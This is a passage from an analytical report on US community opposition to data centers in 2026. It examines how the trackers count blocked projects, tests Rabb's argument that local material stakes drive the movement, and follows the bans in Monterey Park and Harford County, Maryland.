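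In East Whiteland, the developer proposed 1.7 million square feet and later moved ahead with 1.5 million. Relae sized the project at the original 1.7 million, worth about $3 billion by its formula. The 200,000 square feet that opponents removed would be worth $350 million.

Dividing each total by its number of projects gives very different averages:

| Tracker and period | Projects | Announced value | Average per project |
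|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Data Center Watch, first quarter of 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Data Center Watch, second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Heatmap Pro, first quarter of 2026 | 20 | $41.7 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Relae, January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | 35 with a known value | $137–172 billion | $3.9–4.9 billion |
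| Relae, third quarter of 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | $4.0 billion |

Relae's averages are high partly because it leaves out projects under 100 megawatts. At $12 million per megawatt, a project of that size is worth $1.2 billion. Data Center Watch's average may have fallen because opponents were targeting smaller projects, because its researchers were finding more small projects, or because more developers did not disclose costs.

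A few very large projects can also dominate a dollar total. The developer Tract's abandoned Project Range, near Phoenix, was worth $14 billion, as much as nine average projects in Data Center Watch's second-quarter data. The number of projects is therefore a better guide to the trend than their total value.

And the money is mostly hypothetical. In the early 2026 cases that Uptime Intelligence described, nobody had yet invested in physical infrastructure. The sums are the price tags of plans. (They are also easy to misprint. Johnson gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must mean billion, since the third quarter alone came to $64 billion.)

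### Deciding that opposition was the cause

Early in 2026, Natelli Investments dropped plans for a 250-megawatt data center in Wake County, North Carolina, citing zoning changes that had delayed construction. Residents had also protested, petitioned and attended public meetings, as Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *Data center hate is snowballing*. The residents probably stopped the project if their opposition led to the zoning changes, but perhaps not if the county would have changed the rules anyway.

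Relae's policy is to include a project like this if organized opposition was clearly present and "contextually decisive", even when the developer gives a business reason. That is sensible, since developers have good reason not to admit defeat. But someone still has to judge whether the opposition was decisive, and at Relae's standard rate that one judgment would change the total by $3 billion.

Project Range is harder to classify. Planners in the neighboring cities of Goodyear and Buckeye objected in letters to its land use and building heights. The project never reached a public hearing and drew almost no public testimony, though local campaigners were starting to organize. Tract withdrew in April 2024. Relae counts this as community opposition, which is defensible, but the planners probably did more than the residents to bring about the withdrawal.

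The rules can also miss real effects of opposition. Relae excludes projects that failed because they couldn't get financing or a grid connection, even if residents were also fighting them. A lender may have backed out because of the residents' opposition.

Counts of projects cancelled for any reason offer a rough check on counts of those cancelled because of opposition. In October, *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) repeated *Financial Times* figures from the research firm RegLayer, which found that 47 large projects had fallen through in 2026 for reasons that included high interest rates and weak bond markets. Heatmap Pro counted 20 cancellations attributed to opposition in the first quarter and Relae counted 16 in the third, which makes 36 without the second quarter. Either opposition caused most of the failures, or RegLayer uses a stricter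 definition of a large project. The totals are too close to support the idea that opposition is a minor cause of cancellations, but they don't show how large a cause it is.

TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the 45 projects in Data Center Watch's second-quarter count were more than half of the large developments the group had begun tracking in that period. This share is not a failure rate, because Data Center Watch studies political risk and is more likely to notice projects that face opposition. Its records may omit projects that counties approved without objection.

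### Was it a "structural shift"?

Data Center Watch described the first quarter of 2026 as "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike". It said that communities had learned how to fight and that the number of opposition groups had more than doubled, from 396 to 833. Relae's white paper also calls the surge structural. Both organizations sell information about the risk of opposition, and that information is worth more if the risk is permanent.

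In the second quarter, the number of blocked or delayed projects fell by 40 percent, from 75 to 45, and their value fell by almost half. The number of groups rose by only ten, to 843. Signatures grew, but the growth depended heavily on one petition against a project in Tennessee, which collected more than 500,000 signatures, over a third of the quarter's total.

The group's own figures show that opposition has not grown every quarter, but they offer better support for a structural shift in the sense of a lasting move to a higher level. The 45 projects in the second quarter nearly equaled the 48 in all of 2025, when the quarterly average was 12. The value of the projects counts against the claim, since the $68 billion was about 31 percent below the $98 billion the group had reported for the same quarter of 2025, but that comparison depends on a few very large projects.

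The count rose by 437 groups in three months, to 833. Miquel Vila, the group's lead analyst, told Rogelberg that the growth included state and national advocacy organizations as well as grassroots ones. Some of these had existed for years and had only recently taken up data centers. Their involvement is still a real change in the politics, but it means that fewer than 437 new neighborhood groups formed in that time.

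The total may also be lower because a moratorium can keep developers from applying, which leaves no project to block. Such a moratorium adds to a count of restrictions but not to a count of blocked projects. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month pause on June 30. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a moratorium after Google proposed a data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. In August, Independence County, Arkansas, halted data centers through 2031 although nobody had proposed one there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists all three as examples of governments acting before a project arrives.

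A fall in blocked projects can coincide with a rise in opposition. It could equally mean that developers had found friendlier places or proposed fewer projects. Relae counted more than twice as many stopped projects in the third quarter as a year earlier, which suggests that the level stayed high. Its count was still below Heatmap Pro's 20 for the first quarter, though the two trackers use different rules. Cancellations in 2026 clearly ran well above those of early 2025, but three quarters of data from different trackers can't show that the change is permanent.

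### How much has opposition slowed construction?

Converting dollars to power gives a sense of scale. At Relae's $12 million per megawatt, Heatmap Pro's first-quarter cancellations come to about 3.5 gigawatts, and Data Center Watch's blocked or delayed projects to about 10.8. The cancellations equal about 6 percent of the 58 gigawatts that Aterio counted under construction in May, and the larger category about 19 percent. (These aren't rejection rates, for the same reason that Bryce's 89 divided by 769 isn't one.)

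At that pace, opposition would cancel about 14 gigawatts in a year, but many planned data centers never open anyway. Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, told Heatmap that he expected only about 10 percent of the projects underway to be completed. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein think about 35 percent of planned facilities are feasible. If the canceled projects were no more likely to be built than average, opposition would be removing between 1.4 and 4.9 gigawatts a year that companies would otherwise have built.

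This estimate is crude. It is too low if the canceled projects were unusually likely to be built, and some did belong to companies like Google that can afford to finish their projects. It also leaves out delays. It is too high if developers built elsewhere instead.

SemiAnalysis thinks withdrawn projects usually return, either elsewhere or in modified form. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, developers that expect to lose a vote increasingly withdraw first, so that opponents in other counties have no public rejection to point to. They then look for a friendlier jurisdiction or file a modified design. Large companies hold land in several places for this purpose. Relae's cases include examples of this pattern. Tract proposed another project in the Phoenix area after giving up Project Range, and Relae counts Tucson's Project Blue among its 46 cases even though it advanced under county jurisdiction.

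Withdrawing also makes it easier to try again. Google kept the right to refile after three months by withdrawing in Indianapolis, whereas a denial would have meant waiting a year. When Balico asked to withdraw its application in Pittsylvania County, the supervisors voted 5–2 to refuse and then 6–1 to reject the project.

Even a refusal may not last. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that developers have won some of their lawsuits. Fortune reported that work on a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, started within weeks of a vote against it.

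Knuhtsen and colleagues go further and argue that most of the canceled projects barely existed. In April 2026, companies had asked the Texas grid operator to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large loads, mostly data centers, in a state whose record peak demand is about 85 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis considers 311 gigawatts of those requests to be phantom demand. A developer can announce a campus without a customer, financing or equipment, and if a county board refuses it, the refusal blocks nothing that would have been built. Knuhtsen and colleagues say their forecast for the end of 2026 had changed in six months by about 1 percent for the data centers that big technology companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those they rent.

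They are right that many of these projects were speculative, but their forecast for 2026 is weak evidence about the effect of opposition that year. They say it can take more than four years to get from buying land to delivering a data center, and they expect early-stage projects to open in 2028 or later. A wave of refusals in 2026 could therefore do serious damage but barely affect that year's openings. The effect is more likely to appear in openings from 2028 to 2030.

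Clark and Halsey (2026), two researchers at Caltech, argue in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* that the main bottleneck is getting connected to the grid. The biggest operators prefer expanding their existing campuses to finding new sites, so local opposition mostly hurts smaller companies. Clark and Halsey don't estimate how much delay each obstacle causes, but other figures support their argument. SemiAnalysis puts the wait for a grid connection at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, far longer than a typical moratorium. Morgan Stanley projects that American data centers will be short by up to 38 gigawatts of power between 2026 and 2028, much more than even a generous estimate of the capacity that opposition has removed.

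Their argument dates from February, and parts of it are out of date. They noted that Texas had seen no cancellations, but by mid-May Relae listed five stopped or stalled projects there. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley saw the accumulation of local decisions as a constraint beyond the reach of federal policy. The real estate firm CBRE now lists local approvals alongside power and fiber as limits on where companies can build (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*).

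Data center construction still reached a record in the first half of 2026, according to CBRE. Only 1.4 percent of the capacity in the main markets was vacant, so companies were still short of space. Moody's estimated that the six largest builders would spend about $785 billion on capital projects in 2026. In October, *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin, 2026) described large technology companies still pursuing multibillion-dollar sites. Opposition seems to have kept the industry out of particular places and delayed it considerably, but to have had much less effect so far on the total it builds.

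Opposition is also hard to separate from power problems, because a data center's power supply needs permits too. Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, depends on its own gas-fired power and a new pipeline. State regulators postponed their decision on the gas turbines by three months, citing about 7,155 public comments and the developer's plan to change its application. Oracle then replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which still needed the gas. The State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and environmental groups intervened in the federal review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects its first power in 2029.

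## The argument that local, material stakes made the movement succeed

Bryce mostly counts refusals, while the essay on Common Dreams tries to explain them. Common Dreams published it in late April 2026, within days of the city council in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, voting to ban data centers. The author is almost certainly Nicholas Rabb, who had campaigned for the ban. Whole paragraphs of the essay also appear in Poiesis' *Fighting AI Dystopia*, an April 19 newsletter issue whose writer campaigned in Monterey Park and did research at California State University, Los Angeles. Boston Review's *Powering Politics* (2026), a notice for a panel discussion, lists Rabb with the same two roles.

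### The argument in five steps

1. The harm is tangible. A data center is a building in a known place, and residents worry about their bills, water, property values, noise and air.
2. Everyone in the place shares the harm, because they breathe the same air and depend on the same water and grid.
3. Shared harm brings Republicans and Democrats together. Rabb thinks the left objects mainly to environmental damage and the right to tax breaks for developers, while both dislike rising electricity prices and strain on the grid.
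4. Local government has the power to stop the project, by refusing a permit, changing the zoning or adopting a moratorium.
5. The goal is concrete. Campaigners know exactly which decision they want and who has to make it.

In this account, so many people join because the harm is tangible and shared, and they win because of local power and a concrete goal. Most rival explanations address only why people join.

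Rabb's explanation is also not purely local. He thinks contempt for Big Tech helps drive the local fights, and he cites a 2025 Pew survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, with almost no difference between the parties.

Other writers on the left reached similar conclusions. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) suggests that data centers may be the local, immediate and winnable issue that the climate movement has spent decades looking for. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes the movement as the beginnings of a nonpartisan working-class coalition.

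### What Rabb thinks other movements got wrong

Rabb compares the data center campaign with movements he knows firsthand. The youth climate movement of 2018 was fighting changes that are slow and vary from place to place. It also set up local groups to pursue national goals, and he recalls that these groups clashed with people who had organized against local pollution for years. Palestine solidarity relies on empathy with people far away, and organizers he knows have struggled because they asked for vague resolutions. The No Kings rallies against President Trump reject monarchy and authoritarianism, which does not give a city council a specific measure to vote on.

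He advises campaigners to find the local parts of a national system and fight those. Climate campaigners could oppose pollution from nearby oil and gas operations. Palestine campaigners could oppose their own city's support for weapons and surveillance companies, and argue that it comes at the expense of better local jobs. He doesn't want anyone to stop caring about race or foreign policy. He grants that the left may always have believed in organizing this way, but says recent movements have mostly failed to do it.

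In Poiesis' *Is Local Action One of the Best Ways to Fight Big Tech?*, written in February, Rabb recalled earlier fights over coal plants in New Hampshire, a gas pipeline in Boston and the Line 3 oil pipeline in Minnesota. Campaigners lost some of these fights even though all of them concerned tangible infrastructure in particular places. One likely reason is that state and federal regulators usually make the final decision on pipelines and power plants, whereas a city council can often refuse a data center. Local governments have also refused many wind and solar farms, over which they often have similar power. This suggests that Rabb's argument depends more on local legal power than on the tangibility of the harm.

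In the April newsletter, Rabb gives another example, which he left out of the essay. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s had no local building to oppose, but they persuaded towns across the country to pass resolutions against nuclear weapons. Rabb credits them with helping to bring about national treaties.

### Monterey Park, from a group chat to a permanent ban

In November 2025, residents of the San Gabriel Valley, east of Los Angeles, were using a Signal group chat to monitor immigration agents when someone asked about a data center proposal in Monterey Park. Nobody else in the chat had heard of it. According to Valenzuela (2026), Hrag Balian and Emily Chu, a married couple with backgrounds in technology, then read more than a thousand pages of documents from the developer, HMC StratCap, some of which they had to get through public records requests. The company wanted to build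 a 250,000-square-foot data center 500 feet from homes.

Andrew Yip of SGV Progressive Action, a local group founded in 2020, told L.A. TACO in *How to Stop A Data Center in Your Backyard* (2026) that the group's success began with its existing network of volunteers. The group held a teach-in that drew nearly 200 people, and a petition collected thousands of signatures. In January, hundreds of residents packed a council meeting that ran past midnight, and nearly 100 of them spoke. According to Resilience, their worries ranged from air and water pollution to the effect of industrial noise on horses.

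The council adopted a 45-day moratorium, and several members said they favored a complete ban. But the city then moved toward letting voters decide. Rabb was angry at first, because this gave the developer time to campaign. HMC bought Instagram ads, hired public relations firms and sent canvassers door to door. On March 4, the council voted unanimously to put a citywide prohibition on the June ballot as Measure NDC, short for "No Data Center", according to the City of Monterey Park's *Notice of Election* (2026).

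By mid-April, HMC had withdrawn its application, but the council still called a special meeting for April 20 and that week passed three ordinances that prohibited data centers and declared them a public nuisance. On June 2, voters approved Measure NDC by 10,321 to 1,362, or 88.34 percent, according to the official results in Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. (The 86 percent in many news stories comes from an early count.) Governing reported that the city was the first in the US to ban data centers by public vote, and that only another public vote can reverse the ban. In Broadband Breakfast's *Monterey Park Votes to Permanently Ban Data Centers* (2026), councilmember Jose Sanchez said the council wanted the ban to last longer than an ordinance might.

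Most of Rabb's argument fits Monterey Park. Residents faced a specific building, the city had the power to stop it, and the campaign's goal was clear. But the margin in June is less impressive than it looks, because the developer had already left and nobody had an obvious commercial reason to fight for a "no" vote. Monterey Park is also a poor test of whether shared harm unites the parties, because the three politicians whose endorsements Rabb lists, US Representative Judy Chu and two state legislators, are all Democrats. Still, a majority of 88 percent probably included many Republican voters.

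The essay leaves out some nearby campaigns that went less well. One was in the City of Industry, which has very few residents and a council that Rabb calls "intransigent". Organizers persuaded the neighboring cities of El Monte and Montebello to adopt moratoriums, but these can't stop construction in Industry. Local power only helps people who can vote for the officials who hold it, and many of the people a data center in Industry would affect can't vote there.

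Supervisor Hilda Solis proposed a moratorium for the unincorporated parts of Los Angeles County. Nearly 50 people commented at the meeting, but the board decided only to study data centers and educate the public about them. Trade unions had told several supervisors that a ban would cost their members jobs, an argument that Rabb calls an effective "wedge". Building trades unions had also turned out in support of the Monterey Park project, according to *Big Tech Lost in Monterey Park*, from the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank.

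Attention to material stakes may divide people, which is a problem for the claim that material politics produces solidarity. The same data center can provide wages for a construction worker and keep a neighbor awake with its noise, and both effects are material.

The think tank also reports that HMC's parent company is redirecting the money to a data center in Sydney. That is a complete victory for the residents of Monterey Park, but less clearly one for a movement against Big Tech. Rabb argues that a national system can't function without its local parts, but a developer needs only some places to agree. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, worry that the focus on data centers obscures the political and financial power of AI companies. By September, another opinion piece, *Elevating Data Center Activism for the 2028 Election* (Common Dreams, 2026),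 was urging the movement to turn its early wins into lasting policy.

### How well the reasoning holds up

Rabb bases the argument mainly on victories. After the Monterey Park vote, the California planning journal CP&DR wrote in *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) that protests against data centers "rarely prevail". The opponents in Box Elder County, Utah, had nearly everything on Rabb's list, and the county commissioners still approved the project. If the losing campaigns had the same features as the winning ones, those features can't explain why some succeeded and others failed.

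The sociologists Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet criticized their own field for this habit in *Putting Social Movements in Their Place* (2012). They studied 20 American communities facing risky energy projects, chosen whether or not anyone had organized against them, and generally found very little opposition. Similarly, in Heatmap's early count, people were contesting only about 13 percent of planned data centers, though all were physical buildings with neighbors. Some of the uncontested projects were probably too new or too secret to have attracted opponents, but a tangible local threat is clearly not enough to produce opposition.

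A defender could reply that Rabb's argument only requires these features to improve the odds. Heatmap estimates that sustained opposition succeeds 40 percent of the time, a higher rate than most protest movements achieve. Some defeats even support him. Schneier and Sanders describe how Saline Township, Michigan, voted against a data center but settled after the developer sued, and the project went ahead. The township had less power than it seemed to. AI Now Institute's *Reject Data Centers That Do Not Fit Within Locality's Goals* similarly warns that not every local government can ban data centers outright.

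This reply works for Saline but not for Box Elder County, where the commissioners had a choice and ignored the crowd. The argument holds only if officials also agree with the residents or fear losing their seats.

Rabb's evidence for bipartisanship has a different flaw. He cites Data Center Watch's finding that 55 percent of the politicians who took a stand against data centers were Republicans and 45 percent were Democrats. The figure covers politicians involved in fights in 28 states, so it doesn't measure public opinion. It also depends on who holds office where developers want to build. If Republicans held 65 percent of the offices in those places, for example, a 55 percent share would mean that Republican officials were less likely than Democratic ones to speak out. An imbalance like this is plausible because 67 percent of new data centers are in rural areas, according to a Pew figure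 cited in another Common Dreams piece.

Rabb's conclusion still holds, because Gallup has since found that majorities of both parties oppose data centers in their own area, as Spotlight PA (2026) reports. But this agreement doesn't prove that they share a grievance. Democrats might worry about pollution, for example, and Republicans about tax breaks. The journalist David Wallace-Wells, quoted in NextDraft's *Left, Right, and (Data) Center*, thinks a coalition this broad has to bring together groups with their own concerns. Rabb could answer that both parties worry about power prices, which would make prices more important to his argument than water or noise.

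The location of data centers also counts against the claim that everyone suffers equally. Rabb writes that many "are being built in minoritized communities on purpose", and the sites include Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood in Memphis that freedmen founded after the Civil War. *I Stood in Data Center Alley* describes a podcast guest excusing Elon Musk's project there by pointing to the nearby gas plant and wastewater treatment.

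Rabb can partly resolve the contradiction by saying that harm is unequal between places but shared within each of them. A Black neighborhood may get an unfair number of data centers, but everyone who lives there breathes the same exhaust. This argument depends on how large a "place" is. A rise in electricity rates affects a utility's whole territory and a water shortage affects everyone on the same system, but noise and diesel exhaust mostly affect the people closest to the site. Residents on the other side of a city may get the tax revenue without hearing the fans. In Tulsa, Councilor Jackie Dutton complained that developers were choosing the city's poorer districts.

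The choice of sites also complicates this argument. In *Site Fights* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Aldrich argued that governments tend to put unwanted facilities where civil society is weak, because they expect less resistance there. If data center developers do the same, the communities with the most projects may be the least able to refuse them. A movement's list of victories will include many places like Monterey Park, which had an existing network of volunteers and two residents willing to read a thousand pages.

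Older work on protest supports parts of Rabb's case. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Edward Walsh used the phrase "suddenly imposed grievances" for shocks that bring inactive people into politics. An unexpected data center proposal may be a milder example. William Gamson, in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), studied 53 American protest groups and found that those with limited demands generally did better than those trying to displace their opponents, which is good evidence that a concrete goal helps. But John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in 1977 that grievances are common everywhere and that organization and resources often decide which of them become movements. Yip's explanation of the Monterey Park victory is much closer to theirs than to Rabb's.

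### What the rival explanations predict

| Explanation | Where opposition should be strongest | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Local, material stakes | Near the site, whoever owns the project | A quieter design, lower water use or a more remote site |
| Revolt against elites and Big Tech | Where the developer is a famous company or billionaire | Local ownership, more than better engineering |
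| Unease about AI | Wherever people distrust AI, even without a project nearby | Greater trust in AI, or a data center with another purpose |
| Rising power prices | Across a utility's territory, especially where bills have risen | Developers visibly paying their own power costs |
| The number of proposals | Wherever developers propose most, with a steady rejection rate | Fewer proposals |
| Outside funding | Where funded groups work, beginning after they arrive | An end to the funding |

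Bryce puts a cultural revolt first. He thinks people are tired of what some British writers call the "lanyard class", meaning professionals and managers who tell others what is good for them. He also thinks people are fighting Big Tech at the zoning board because they can't fight it online. As evidence, he cites University of Arizona students booing Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, when he talked about AI in a May 2026 commencement speech, and a 2025 Gallup poll in which only five of 18 institutions inspired less confidence than big technology companies.

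The booing is good evidence of anger at Big Tech, but the students weren't voting on a data center. Bryce's ten reasons are also less cultural than the first one suggests. They include water, noise, power bills and the small number of jobs, and he concludes that the projects don't offer communities enough value. One of his examples, which Rabb could also have used, is a JPMorgan Chase data center in Orangeburg, New York, that received nearly $77 million in tax breaks to create one permanent job.

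Bryce's wind and solar database also poses a problem for his argument. He says people fight wind farms in the same way, but wind farms don't collect anyone's data or threaten to automate anyone's job. Anger at Big Tech may explain why data centers attract more opponents than wind farms did, but neighbors united against large projects without it.

Unease about AI also can't explain all of the opposition. It could help explain why Independence County, Arkansas, halted data centers even though nobody had proposed one. But noise was reason enough to object in Chandler, Arizona, where residents were complaining about a data center's constant hum in 2014, long before the AI boom, and in Hood County, Texas, where residents have been fighting the noise of a cryptocurrency mine.

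The power-price explanation overlaps with Rabb's argument, because a higher bill is a material harm. But the two differ on where opposition should be strongest. If bills are the main concern, someone 30 miles from the site should object about as much as someone next door with the same utility. If people vote on the increases they believe in, as Bryce argues, the explanation is harder to test, because the places where rates rose may not be the places where people fear increases. The Trump administration has encouraged technology companies to pay for the extra energy costs of their data centers. If power prices drive the opposition, it should ease where people believe companies are paying those costs.

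The growth in proposals must explain part of the rise in rejections, and Bryce himself says that opposition grows as projects multiply. It doesn't explain why any particular town objects, so it is compatible with all the other explanations. If councils were also refusing a larger share of proposals, it couldn't be the complete explanation.

Secrecy is another possible cause. In The New Republic's *Opposing Data Centers Can Save Democracy*, the writer and organizer Astra Taylor argues that Americans are frustrated partly because companies are building without residents' knowledge or consent. In the same magazine's *Data Centers Are the Enemy We've All Been Waiting For*, Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute describes proposals that seem to appear overnight, but also stresses the immediate effects of construction traffic and diesel generators. If secrecy is the main grievance, an otherwise identical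 project should meet much less resistance when the developer announces everything early.

Some of these motives may matter at different stages of a person's involvement. A column reposted by Low (2026) suggests that the risk of living beside a data center gets people to their first meeting, while anger at corruption and corporate power keeps them involved. If so, surveys of committed activists would tend to exaggerate the political motives, and interviews at a first hearing would exaggerate the local ones.

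### The claim that outsiders are paying for it

Two conservative energy groups, the American Energy Institute and Power the Future, blame outside or foreign money for the opposition. Bryce also quotes a conservative group he doesn't name that calls foreign funding of the movement "classic political warfare". He rejects all these claims, pointing to the crowd in Box Elder County.

Writers with very different politics agree with him. In *Daniel's Digest*, the conservative commentator Horowitz calls the backlash the most organic grassroots movement in years. On the left, ZNetwork's *The Fight Against Data Centers* finds no party or central organization coordinating the protests. Both sympathize with opponents of data centers, so neither is neutral, but a shared left-wing or right-wing agenda can't explain their agreement.

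Monterey Park offers better evidence, because the order of events is known. The campaign did have some outside support. The Pacific Research Institute reports that donors included staff from the Asian Pacific Environmental Network and the union SEIU 2015, along with other advocacy groups from outside the city. This was ordinary American political fundraising and didn't involve foreign money. Local people had started opposing the project after a question in a group chat, months before there was a ballot measure to fund. Donations may have helped the campaign reach voters in June, but the developer had left by then. HMC was paying for its own campaign while the project was still active.

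## Harford County, Maryland, and three places with different outcomes

Harford County, northeast of Baltimore, is nearly the political opposite of Monterey Park. Donald Trump carried it in 2024, and Republicans hold the county executive's office and most seats on the county council. On June 9, 2026, the council voted 7–0 to ban data centers, about two months after residents first heard a rumor of one. Members of both parties voted for the ban, so Harford is better evidence than Monterey Park for Rabb's claim that the issue unites them. The county executive opposed data centers almost from the start, so it is less clear that the residents' campaign caused the ban.

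### From a rumor to a ban

Bryan Cornell lives in Joppa, in a house he built on his grandparents' farm, with his parents next door and his daughter one house over. In April 2026 he heard that Mountain Branch, the golf course behind his property, might become a data center campus. *Counties scramble to respond to data centers, setting moratoriums, a ban* (Nachman, 2026) reports that he panicked and thought about selling. He and Krissy Flatau, who lives across the street from the course, then founded a group called Our Land, Our Home, Our Harford.

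The group's petition, *Stop Data Centers in Harford County, MD*, went online on April 21 and collected 5,793 signatures. It opposes solar farms as well as data centers, and in May some residents also asked the council to ban battery storage. This fits Bryce's view that people fight both kinds of project for similar reasons.

At first the demands were modest. In WMAR's *'We need real action'*, Brian Tawney, one of Cornell's neighbors, said they were not trying to stop every data center in the county and that a 90-day pause would be "a great start". By August, Cornell and Flatau wanted no data centers anywhere in Maryland.

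The industry had reached the council before the residents did. On April 14, a data center group gave the council a presentation, and Kelly Schulz, who heads the Maryland Tech Council, a trade association, took questions. A week later Councilman Jacob Bennett, a Democrat, proposed the 90-day moratorium. Oladimeji (2026), in *Harford County weighs 90-day data center moratorium*, quotes him as wanting time to study data centers and write rules for them before a developer arrived. (By May, Baltimore Fishbowl (2026) was giving the length as 180 days. Bennett may have extended it, or one of the reports is wrong.)

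Bennett's plan worried people who wanted no data centers at all, since a county usually writes rules for something it intends to allow. On May 8, County Executive Bob Cassilly submitted a bill to ban data centers. He said many residents saw the moratorium as opening "Pandora's Box", Baltimore Fishbowl reported. Cornell and Flatau told Hines-Acosta (2026) that they had pushed for a ban because they thought a moratorium would only lead to more data centers.

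The council held its hearing on the moratorium on May 19. Before the public spoke, Bennett suggested turning Cassilly's bill into emergency legislation, which takes effect as soon as the executive signs it. Residents had asked for this the week before, and it would make Bennett's moratorium unnecessary. The council agreed unanimously and dropped the moratorium, according to WMAR's *Harford County Council moves forward with emergency legislation to ban data centers*.

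The golf course's owner, Bill Vasilakopoulos, made his case publicly for the first time that night. He called himself "the target of this legislation" and asked for strict local standards on power, water and noise instead of a ban. He had put his plans on a website, and his general manager presented a community benefits agreement with commitments to preserve land, protect taxpayers and hire locally. Union leaders supported him. Ryan Ambrose of UA Local 486, which represents plumbers and steamfitters, argued that a ban would send the jobs and revenue elsewhere.

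On June 9, the council chamber filled up and others waited outside. WMAR's *Harford County Council unanimously votes to ban data centers* reported 46 speakers for and against. The station had also reported about 46 speakers on May 19, so it may have used one figure twice. A county official, Steven Overbay, told the council that a single hyperscale data center could use as much electricity as 100,000 homes, roughly the number of households in Harford. The council then prohibited data centers in every zoning district.

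Overbay's comparison matches the IEA's figure for a 100-megawatt site. He also warned that a data center would raise residents' bills, but the ban can only partly prevent that, because Harford shares the Mid-Atlantic grid with its neighbors and a data center across the county line would also add to demand. If Ambrose is right about where the jobs will go, Harford could lose the revenue while its residents still pay part of any increase in electricity costs.

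### Did the campaign cause the ban?

Cassilly said in April that the county code did not permit data centers anywhere. This seems to be right for a hyperscale campus, but the code was less clear than he made it sound. Jimmy Paquette, a resident who wants to keep hyperscale data centers out, examined the records and reports in *Bill No. 26-011 Has Passed. Now Defend It* (2026) that a county hearing examiner approved the expansion of a Verizon telecommunications site near Aberdeen in October 2022 and called it a "communications station/data center". The code also already defined a "data processing center". Cassilly's press release gave the danger of "future interpretation of the zoning code" as a reason for the ban. The ban therefore closed off a route that an administration friendlier to data centers might have used.

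Oladimeji and WMAR both reported that no developer had a formal application pending in April, and coverage of the later hearings mentions no filing. But a data center was still a real possibility. A council member confirmed in April that an unnamed developer was looking at the golf course, outside companies had asked Cassilly's administration to change the zoning code, and by May the course's owner was openly promoting a plan.

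Cassilly also argued that Harford did not have enough electricity for a hyperscale data center and that allowing one would be "grossly irresponsible". If he was right about the electricity, the Mountain Branch plan might have failed even without a ban. He partly blamed Maryland's green energy policies for the state's shortage of power. Monterey Park also banned data centers, but its politics were quite different, and few campaigners there would have blamed green energy policies.

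These facts suggest the golf course was unlikely to become a data center soon, whatever the neighbors did. The developer would have needed the council to change the code over the executive's objections, and would then have needed a large supply of electricity.

The campaign probably turned a pause into a ban. In his April reply to the petition, Cassilly opposed any bill to bring data centers in, but he also wrote that the county needed to understand the problems better "before we can properly consider any data center legislation", which suggests he had not ruled them out for good. Within a month he proposed a permanent ban and cited residents' fears as a reason. The council changed its position more than he did. In April it was hearing from the industry and considering how to regulate it. Residents then demanded a ban at more than ten meetings in a row, and in June all seven members voted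 for one. Maryland also held its primaries that month, which gave officials a good reason to listen to residents.

The ban was easier to pass because the landowner had only a website, so the council had no application to deny or approval to revoke.

The ban may be hard to defend in court. Paquette points out that it is one sentence long and defines no terms, so it covers both a 500-megawatt AI campus and a small telephone switching station. In CBS News' *Harford County becomes first in Maryland to outright ban data centers*, he predicted that a developer would sue and that a judge would ask what a data center is. The Maryland Tech Council called the bill "vague, legally dubious". State Senator J.B. Jennings also worried about its wording, and county council members said they were willing to amend it later.

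If a judge struck down Harford's ban, the old code would presumably apply again, and by Paquette's own account that code gave developers no opening. He therefore goes too far when he argues that losing in court would leave the county worse off than never passing a ban. The state legislature may be a greater danger than the courts. Jennings expects it to take up data centers in its next session, and residents had already asked in May for protection against a state override. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that stops its counties from limiting data centers.

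By August 10, 13 Maryland counties had adopted moratoriums, according to Nachman. *How 2 political outsiders led the push for Maryland's first data center ban* (Bansil, 2026) reported that in mid-September Harford was still the only county in the state with a permanent ban.

### Which trackers would count Harford

Harford would count once under Bryce's rules, as a restriction, and The Information's count of active bans would also include it. Bommarito's inventory covers moratoriums up to April, including some that were only proposed. It could therefore list Harford for Bennett's pause, which never took effect, but not for the ban.

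The counts of projects are harder to predict. Heatmap Pro records cancellations, and Vasilakopoulos doesn't seem to have dropped his plan, since Bansil's article still describes his campus as proposed. Relae has a category for projects stopped by new zoning, and the opposition in Harford was plainly strong enough to qualify. But Relae would have to decide whether a plan without an application is a project, and whether a ban can stop something the zoning code already didn't allow. Data Center Watch might well count the campus as blocked.

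### Frederick County: 20,000 signatures and no vote

Opponents in Frederick County, west of Baltimore, collected more than three times as many signatures as those in Harford but achieved much less. The project they were fighting was years further along. Developers had bought 2,100 acres in the south of the county in 2021 for a hyperscale campus called Quantum Frederick. In 2023, County Executive Jessica Fitzwater called a pause and set up a working group to write rules for the project. *How data centers came to dominate politics in Maryland's purplest county* (Willis, 2026) describes Frederick as home to the state's only large-scale data center development.

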